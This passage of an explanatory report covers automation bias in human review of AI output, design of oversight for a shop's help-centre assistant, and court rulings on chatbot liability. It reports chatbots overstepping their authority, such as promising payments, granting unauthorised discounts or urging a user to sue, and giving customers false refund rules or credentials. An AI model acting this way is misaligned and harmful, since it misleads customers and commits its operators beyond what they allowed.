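Medical trials with a comparison group provide stronger evidence that wrong suggestions do harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors, all registered in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave one group the recommendations unchanged and gave the other group a version with errors planted in three of the six.

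Doctors who received unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The second group still received sound advice on three of the six cases, so their scores probably fell further on the other three. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but their training evidently didn't fully protect them from the errors.

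Experience helps people catch errors somewhat. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product look reliable, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

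| Radiologist's experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The product wasn't real, and the review warns against applying these figures directly to ordinary practice. Other experts resisted wrong advice better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists made their own estimate from a tissue sample before seeing the AI's. In 560 assessments, they gave up a correct judgment for a wrong suggestion 38 times (about 7%) and corrected a mistake after seeing correct advice 29 times. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the chance of accepting a wrong suggestion was higher than 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

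*A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four of the latter tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who are paid to finish quickly and had little reason to care about the answers. This is a fair reason to doubt that the emissions experiment applies to a returns manager, who knows the policy and has to live with the consequences. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise alone isn't a reliable defence against automation bias.

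Human review can still catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of speech software that writes medical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to spot than wrong words, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A lost condition such as "from 1 October" is an omission.

People don't always approve drafts without thinking. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Many felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but objective measurements didn't consistently show that the drafts saved time. A company shouldn't assume that an owner will settle a report faster because the assistant has written the new text.

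### Airbnb's support staff

A company might still have these problems if it treats its own staff as the standard of truth. The checking agent Walker couldn't verify about a quarter of the claims in staff replies. *Agent-in-the-Loop* gives more detail about the mistakes staff make when they report on a knowledge base.

The study took place at Airbnb, where 40 members of the support staff annotated more than 5,000 cases while they helped customers. For each case, they compared two AI-written replies, recorded whether they used one and why, judged whether the documents behind the reply were relevant, and flagged any missing knowledge. Human experts and a language model then compared these annotations with what the staff member had actually written to the customer. They found four kinds of mismatch:

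- A staff member preferred one reply but used the other.
- Someone rejected a reply because of its formatting, then used the same formatting.
- Someone relied on a policy but marked the policy document as irrelevant.
- Someone gave a customer an essential detail, such as a refund amount, but didn't flag that the documents lacked it.

The last two would directly mislead a content owner. A document that staff wrongly mark as irrelevant may disappear from later searches, and nobody will write the missing entry if nobody reports it.

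The researchers also tested whether it matters when staff annotate. In about 2,000 cases, some staff annotated during the conversation and others after it ended. The table shows how often the checkers agreed with the staff, averaged over the human and model verdicts.

| Annotation | During the conversation | Afterwards | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better | 67.5% | 66.9% | 1.3 minutes |
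| Whether staff used it, and why | 75.5% | 75.2% | 1.0 minute |
| Whether the documents were relevant | 94.6% | 95.1% | 1.9 minutes |
| What knowledge was missing | 76.5% | 63.9% | 1.6 minutes |

Only the reports of missing knowledge got clearly worse when they were delayed, presumably because people forget which fact they had to look up elsewhere. A help centre should therefore ask staff about gaps straight away and leave less urgent questions until later.

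The median report of missing knowledge took 1.6 minutes, but a few took much longer and raised the mean to 3.4 minutes. The total workload is the mean multiplied by the number of reports, so a manager who used the median instead would set aside less than half the time needed.

These checks measured whether an annotation matched the reply, not whether the reply was true. If one of the shop's staff wrongly believes the refund window is 30 days, tells the customer so and marks the outdated article as relevant, the annotation matches the reply and the checkers have nothing to flag. The checkers were also an imperfect standard. For missing knowledge annotated afterwards, the human checkers agreed with staff 70.3% of the time and the model only 57.6%.

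### Sending fewer reports, in a better order

The hospital evidence suggests that removing false alarms is more useful than labelling the remaining alerts as important. All 38,409 alerts had the label "very severe", and prescribers still overrode most of them. The software looked for interactions over too long a period and didn't account for patients' test results. A help centre makes a similar mistake if it flags a 14-day window for sale items as contradicting a 30-day window for everything else.

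One pair of blood-thinning drugs caused 49.8% of those alerts, so correcting one rule could have removed up to half the workload. The shop should look for the same pattern in its suspected-error log. If the owner keeps dismissing reports about prices with and without tax, someone should correct the detector before it sends more.

Ranking the reports helps when there are still too many to read. With 20 hours available, the owner in the opening illustration could check 120 of the 629 reports. A random 120 would include about 63 real faults. Sorting by the number of readers and the harm of a wrong answer wouldn't necessarily find more faults, but the faults found would affect more people or harm them more. To find more, the assistant also has to rank the reports by how likely they are to be right, for instance using CLAIRE's scores.

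The case for ranking reports by reach and harm rests mostly on arithmetic, since none of these studies compared content owners given ranked lists with owners given unranked ones. The owner should also look at a few reports from the bottom of the list each month, because the ranking may be wrong. Pharmacists at the teaching hospital did a similar check by reviewing overridden alerts. They made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases, but prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations.

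### Showing the evidence beside the edit

Wikipedia editors found more contradictions when CLAIRE showed them the conflicting passages, which is some direct evidence for this remedy. But it has limits, since participants in the emissions experiment missed most of the errors that depended on a rule, even with the source table in front of them.

The assistant should therefore use its report to point out the evidence that the owner is likely to overlook. For the refund article, it could place the old text, the new text and the full policy sentence together, highlight "from 1 October", and ask which customers the new text covers. It could also give the best argument against the edit. When Semnani and colleagues built their test set, they showed annotators an argument that a fact was consistent and an argument that it wasn't. This gives a reader a reason to doubt the first explanation, though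 the researchers didn't test whether it improved people's decisions.

The assistant could also hide the proposed edit until the owner has read the policy and written down what the article should say. The specialists with the tissue samples worked in this order, and they rarely gave up a correct judgment. The study doesn't establish that the order was the reason, and the extra step would waste time when the fault is just a broken link.

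The form can also influence the decision. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants let more errors through than the others, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). If approving an edit takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, the shop will probably approve more edits, both good and bad. For allergy advice, where a bad edit is much worse than an unnecessary rejection, rejecting an edit should be easier than approving it.

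### When the owner doesn't reply

A deadline with a default action keeps a report from staying open indefinitely. None of these studies tested such a deadline, so the shop has to choose the default action by comparing the downsides of each option.

As in the earlier comparison for the refund article, publishing the edit is reasonable if a mistake would do little harm, but withholding it is better if the harm would be serious. That comparison doesn't account for the risk that owners will stop reading the reports if they know edits will go live anyway. If an owner doesn't reply, the log should show "no reply" instead of "approved", and the report should go to a second named person. Withholding the edit puts more pressure on the owner, because staff who have to answer 13 refund questions a day will soon ask why.

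### Checking samples and planting errors

If the assistant makes 200 low-risk edits a week, a person could check a random 20 of them. This detects widespread failures well but often misses rare mistakes. A sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one bad edit if 10% of the edits are bad, but only a 33% chance if 2% are.

The reviewer also has to recognise the bad edit. Suppose 10% of the edits are bad and the reviewer catches 77% of the errors, as people did with figures from the wrong row or column. The chance of finding at least one is about 80%, down from 88% for a reviewer who catches every error. If the reviewer catches only 31%, as with errors that broke a rule, the chance is 47%. Several samples in a row with no errors found may mean that the edits are good or that reviewers are missing the bad ones.

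Airbnb combined a model's check of every annotation with human checks of a sample. When the researchers removed the model's filter, the search found fewer of the relevant documents and the citations got worse, but the share of correct replies stayed at 88.0%. An automatic check is therefore useful for removing careless annotations, but there is little evidence so far that it makes answers more accurate.

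Planting known errors is the most direct way to find out how good the reviewers are. The shop would add some deliberately bad edits to the review queue, where customers can't see them, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they catch 15 out of 20, their true rate is probably between 53% and 89%, so the shop would need more planted errors to get a precise figure. It should include edits that drop a condition as well as edits that get a digit wrong. It should also include some correct edits, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

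The shop can also use the result to estimate how many bad edits its reviewers missed. If they catch 75% of the planted errors and reject 30 bad edits that the assistant made, there were probably about 40 such edits, and ten got through. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

Asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor way to tell whether they have caught the errors. Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School tested how people rely on ChatGPT in three experiments with more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Participants answered seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had set up to give wrong answers about half the time. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Access to ChatGPT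 also raised people's confidence in their own answers by 11.7 percentage points.

Telling reviewers about their mistakes may improve their work. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the other half, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. In the emissions experiment, a bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference, which suggests that the feedback had more effect, although the tasks were very different. A shop can give its help centre reviewers immediate feedback by planting errors, because it already knows the right answers.

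## Who answers for a fault that the assistant found or missed?

When a customer loses money because of a fault that a reviewer or an assistant missed, courts have mostly held the organisation that runs the assistant responsible. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

### What happened to Jake Moffatt

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The website's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares and that customers who had already travelled could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the ordinary price and applied for the reduction on 17 November.

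The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to another page of the website. That page contradicted the answer, saying that the bereavement policy didn't cover requests made after the trip. In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt didn't get the refund.

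Air Canada told the tribunal, without explaining why, that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "remarkable". He decided that a chatbot is part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on the site, including what appears in a chat.

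The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers answered that Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another.

The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation. This requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, or C$812.02 altogether. (His total for the two tickets is C$10 less than the sum of their prices, so the award seems to be slightly too low.)

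Nobody established why the chatbot gave the wrong refund rule. PYMNTS calls the rule "fabricated", but the airline didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the rule could also have come from an outdated entry. The cause matters for fixing the fault, but Moffatt didn't need to know it to make his claim. A customer given a wrong answer can make the same claim whether the source, the search or the model was at fault.

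### How much weight does the ruling carry?

The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, according to Lerners, a Canadian law firm. Rivers decided the case from documents alone, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline relied on its contract terms but didn't supply a copy of them. A better-prepared company might present a stronger defence.

The tribunal's decisions can also be challenged. In *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025), for example, an applicant asked the BC Supreme Court to review another of the tribunal's rulings about an airline.

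Courts in other countries don't have to follow *Moffatt*. Jasper Wong, writing in Counsel magazine, considers the question open in English law and says *Moffatt* appears to be the only decision directly on point. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) expects an English court to reason similarly, but says that how much oversight of a chatbot is reasonable remains unsettled. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha found no reported South African case about a chatbot in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (2026), but they think the tribunal's reasoning could persuade judges there.

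*Moffatt* is persuasive mainly because it needed no new law about AI. Rivers applied an ordinary rule about careless statements to customers, and many legal systems already have such rules.

### Later rulings

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, gave a more detailed ruling on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, which offers cosmetic treatments, and later published the judgment. In April 2025, Aesthetify's chatbot told a visitor that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed specialist training. The chatbot also gave them two specialist titles that don't exist.

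Both sides agreed that the texts behind the chatbot contained no false information about the directors' qualifications. The website had at some point advertised other doctors at the practice as specialists, so the model may have confused them with the directors. The court still attributed the statements to Aesthetify, because the company ran the chatbot and could control how it answered. An organisation can therefore be liable for false statements its assistant generates, even if its knowledge base is accurate.

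The court treated Aesthetify's repair of its chatbot as evidence against the company. After a warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off. It later added an instruction to answer neutrally when someone asked about specialists, and a filter that blocked that word. The court reasoned that a company that could do this so easily must have had control of the chatbot, and could reasonably have prevented the error before launch. The repair also didn't remove the legal risk of repetition. Under German law, that usually takes a formal promise backed by a penalty, which Aesthetify had refused to give. Another false claim of this kind could now bring a fine of up to €250,000.

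Aesthetify argued that customers know chatbots make mistakes and check the answers. The court found no basis for this, and thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. A small warning under the chat window may therefore offer little protection.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two doctors as liable, but the order is against their company. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, calls the ruling a landmark. The ruling could still change, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and in June CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the case as not final.

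Other German rulings concern people an AI system described wrongly, rather than customers it misled. A Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*. A Hamburg court ruled similarly on the chatbot Grok's false statement about an association's funding, as summarised in the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

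A Chinese court decided the other way in January 2026, when the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim over a wrong answer from a general AI app. The user had asked about a university in June 2025, and the app invented a campus. It then promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that the user sue. The user sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG explains that the court required fault by the provider, not just a wrong answer, and held that the app's promise didn't bind the company.

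The Hangzhou case is less relevant to the shop than it may look, because the app's developer couldn't be expected to know every university's campuses, while the shop sets its own refund window. Liang also lists RAG among the safeguards that have helped Chinese providers defend themselves, but it would be a poor defence for the shop because RAG retrieves an outdated refund article as reliably as a correct one.

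DLA Piper had found no similar decision in the United States by June 2026. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether the AI's answer caused it.

DLA Piper also suggests that courts may be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they took care. This fits the German order, which prohibited a statement without requiring proof of fault. It fits *Moffatt* less well, because Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. The airline had offered no evidence of how it checked the chatbot, so we can't tell from the case whether good checks would have been a defence.

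### What changes once the organisation has a warning

In February 2023, Air Canada's representative told Moffatt that the airline had noted the error. If the chatbot had given another customer the same answer in March, that customer would have had a stronger case, because the airline already had reason to suspect a problem.

KSL TV's *What is a company's obligation to customers* (2024) reports that an AI system agreed to pay Robert Brown, a home-warranty customer in Utah, $3,000 towards a new air conditioner, and that the company then refused to pay. Brown said an employee told him that the system had been running for about a week and was "miscommunicating to a lot of people". If that is accurate, the company knew about the problem and left the system on. Katie Hass, the director of the state's consumer protection division, said that a company is responsible for what its representatives say,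 and that a robot can be a representative.

An assistant that looks for faults routinely produces dated warnings of this kind. In the earlier example, the shop's refund window changed on 1 October and the assistant reported the article on 16 October. The table compares what happened with a version in which nobody read the report and the assistant kept answering "30 days" until the end of November.

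| Customers who asked | What the suspected-error log shows | How it affects the shop |
|---|---|---|
| About 200, before the report | No report yet | The shop must explain why nobody had updated the article |
| About 27, while the owner decided | A prompt report, with questions going to staff | Good evidence of care, if staff gave the right answer |
| About 600, if nobody read the report | A report that named the error, and no action | Strong evidence that the shop had a warning and ignored it |

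None of these rulings decides whether a company "knows" something that its software has flagged but no employee has read. A court could well say that it does, since *Moffatt* treated the chatbot as part of the company's own website. Even if the court disagreed, the shop could still be liable for negligence if it should have known about the danger, and it would be hard to argue that a reasonable shop would leave warnings from its own system unread.

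A manager who chose, out of caution, not to look for faults would remove one kind of evidence, but customers would still send screenshots, as Moffatt did, and the shop would mislead more people. The court in Hamm didn't excuse Aesthetify for failing to anticipate the error, because it was obvious that patients would ask about the doctors' qualifications. It is equally obvious that a shop's customers will ask about refund deadlines.

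The stronger worry is that the log will make the company's conduct look worse than it was. If the owner has time to read only some of the reports from a first audit, a lawyer could later pick out an unread one that turned out to be right. But an unconfirmed report isn't proof of a fault, and an owner who postpones it for a good reason hasn't necessarily been careless. The log should therefore record why the owner left a report for later, such as that the article had three readers a month and an error would have done each of them very little harm.

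Companies may also hesitate to correct an article because the correction could look like an admission. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops a claimant from using a later repair to prove negligence. The claimant can still use the repair to show that the company had control or that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes those points. The German court drew similar conclusions from Aesthetify's filter, so a company that denies control over its assistant may lead claimants to use its correction as evidence in either country. Even so, leaving the article wrong would create new claims every day.

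### Duties to investigate, correct and keep records

According to an October 2026 legal analysis on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles, a wrong chatbot answer can trigger existing duties to investigate, correct or preserve records, but not every wrong answer does. The law behind the analysis's main examples supports this qualification.

Regulation E covers electronic payments from US consumers' bank accounts. If a customer reports an error in a payment, the bank must generally finish its investigation within ten business days. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* explains that the bank can take up to 45 calendar days if it meets certain conditions. The regulation also requires the bank to correct a confirmed error within one business day. For credit cards, Regulation Z generally requires a written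 notice to a particular address within 60 days of the first statement with the error.

These rules protect a customer whose payment or bill is wrong. They don't require a bank to correct every faulty help article, and they don't cover the shop's refund window. The shop's reason to correct its article comes from the general law on careless or misleading statements, which sets no deadline.

The payment rules still matter for an assistant because a customer may type "that transfer was not mine" into the chat. Whether this counts as formal notice depends on the message, the channel and the bank's procedures. If it does, and the assistant replies without passing the message to the disputes team, the bank's ten days could run out. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* recommends checking that disputes from every channel reach the right contact. The bank needs this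 handoff even when every article is correct. If the assistant has been giving customers the wrong instructions for disputes, it should also escalate the article behind them.

The duty to preserve records applies more widely. In the United States, a company must take reasonable steps to keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. National Law Review's *AI Chats Are Discoverable* describes courts applying the ordinary rules on electronic records to conversations with AI. In one example, a Delaware court cited a chief executive's private business chats with ChatGPT. There is no obvious reason to treat a customer's conversation differently.

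The article warns that a company that loses such records risks penalties or an adverse inference (an assumption that the missing evidence would have hurt its case). Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal court can make that assumption about lost electronic records only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. Other bodies can be less strict about drawing inferences from missing evidence. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight was right.

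The shop normally deletes customers' addresses after 30 days, so it has to stop doing this for anyone who threatens to sue. It should also keep their conversations, the article version they relied on and the related log entry until the dispute is over.

The shop should not keep every visitor's full conversation by default, because recording chats carries its own legal risk. Mondaq's *AI Chatbot Regulation* cites an analysis in which US lawsuits over chat recording as illegal wiretapping rose from 2 in 2021 to 30 in 2025. The claims usually depend on whether the visitor agreed to the recording, so the shop should get clear consent before it stores a conversation.

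### What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on logs and human oversight apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that selects job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits, or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to monitor it, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider.

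The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

These duties don't apply to an ordinary customer-service assistant like the shop's, even after those dates, because explaining a refund policy is not a high-risk use. Article 50 does apply. It requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't cover whether the shop's article on refunds is correct.

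The same assistant could become high-risk if it were used for a different task. A public body's chatbot that explains the rules for housing benefit is probably not high-risk, but one that assesses whether a particular person qualifies probably is. An organisation should therefore recheck the classification whenever it lets an assistant do more than answer questions.

US law has a similar gap for customer-service chatbots. California's SB 243 requires safeguards for companion chatbots but excludes customer-service ones, according to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*. In Australia, however, general consumer law already covers the shop's problem. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* identifies refunds as a particular danger, since a chatbot that wrongly denies a customer a remedy can amount to misleading conduct by the retailer.

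Financial firms face stricter expectations. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, applies its existing rules on supervision and record-keeping to AI. Its 2026 oversight report suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people check the outputs for errors. It also warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their authority, and that their reasoning can be hard to trace. The report creates no new legal duties, but a brokerage that lets an assistant rewrite knowledge-base articles should expect questions about all these points.

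### The argument for automatic correction

Since the organisation is usually liable either way, there is a case for correcting faults as fast as possible without involving a person. In the earlier cost comparison, correcting the refund article at once was much cheaper than reporting it and continuing to answer. A fault that lasts an hour also produces fewer legal claims than one that lasts a week.

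The savings depend on the edits being right. A bad edit is the shop's own statement, just as the original article was, and under *Moffatt* it would make no difference that software wrote the edit. A fall in claims wouldn't prove that the edits were good, because customers may never complain about an edit that wrongly shortens the refund window.

A supporter of automation could reply that people make bad edits too. This is a good answer for broken links and spelling mistakes, since the assistant's error rate can be low and a mistake does little harm. It is much less convincing for entries about refund rights, because nobody has yet published how often an assistant's edits make an entry worse.

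### The argument for a named owner

The case for a named owner holds even if people are no more accurate than the assistant, because a person can explain the fault and act on it. A customer, a senior manager or a court can ask the returns manager why the article gave 30 days, what evidence they saw, and why the correction took two days. The returns manager can also settle the policy if the legal department and the sales director disagree, and can make amends, for example by honouring the 30 days for the 40 or so customers whose real deadline had already passed.

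An assistant can't reliably make that kind of commitment. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to give discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to offer 80% off, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business cancelled. A person with authority had to decide what to do about the offer, whether or not a court would have enforced it.

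A good log can be a better record of an edit than a person's memory, because it shows exactly which passage the assistant compared with the article and when. But it doesn't show why the shop allowed the assistant to edit refund articles. Someone chose to give that permission, and the assistant's own account of its edit can't justify the choice.

Someone who makes a statement or a promise normally takes on a commitment to the listener. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating a chatbot as a proxy for a person or company doesn't explain who has made this commitment when the statement comes from a chatbot. On his account, the chatbot itself seems the best candidate, but then either chatbots don't really make statements or we need a broader idea of responsibility.

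Courts have largely avoided this problem by asking who runs the website. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) points out that an AI system can't owe a customer a duty of care or be sued for damages, so liability has to fall on a business or a person. Holding the business liable was enough to get Moffatt C$812.02, but it doesn't require anyone inside the company to understand what went wrong, which is the practical reason to name an owner as well.

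The shop can keep edits fast and still have an owner for every one if the returns manager approves a list of edits that the assistant may make alone, and answers for that list. If the assistant replaced a dead link badly, the manager would have to explain why link replacements were on the list and how the shop checked them, but wouldn't have to pretend to have read each one.

### When the owner only takes the blame

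Naming an owner can also protect the organisation at that person's expense. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After the plane's speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them alone hides how automation had shaped their job and left them with less practice at flying.

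A content owner can easily end up in a similar position. An owner with two hours a week would need about a year to check all 629 reports in the earlier audit example. Even an owner with enough time can overlook a dropped condition such as "for purchases from 1 October". It would be unfair to blame the owner if the company had designed a review screen that made the condition easy to miss.

The court rulings offer some protection against this. Air Canada and Aesthetify were liable as companies, and neither could pass the claim to the chatbot. Hass said companies had long tried similar excuses about human staff, such as blaming a rogue salesperson for an impossible offer. A shop that blamed its returns manager for approving a bad edit would probably do no better against a customer. But these rulings concern what the company owes to outsiders, and don't stop it from disciplining the manager for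 a failure caused by too little time or a badly designed form.

Elish's objection is therefore strong against owners who exist only on paper, but it doesn't show that assistants should correct policy without an owner. The shop would do better to give the returns manager real control than to remove the manager from the process, which would prevent unfair blame but leave nobody to decide whether the 40 late customers get their money back.

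The AI Act's requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems are a useful standard, even though they don't bind the shop. The returns manager needs the training to understand what the assistant does, enough working hours to handle the expected number of reports, and the power to reject an edit or stop the refund answers without asking permission. The shop can check this in its log. If the manager had five hours a month for reports that needed 30, a missed fault is evidence of a problem with the workload as well as evidence about the manager.

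The person who sets that workload should be accountable too. Inside Retail reports that legal advisers recommend assigning each chatbot to an executive. If the returns manager reports in writing that the queue is too long and the executive keeps the assistant running unchanged, the log should record that decision under the executive's name.
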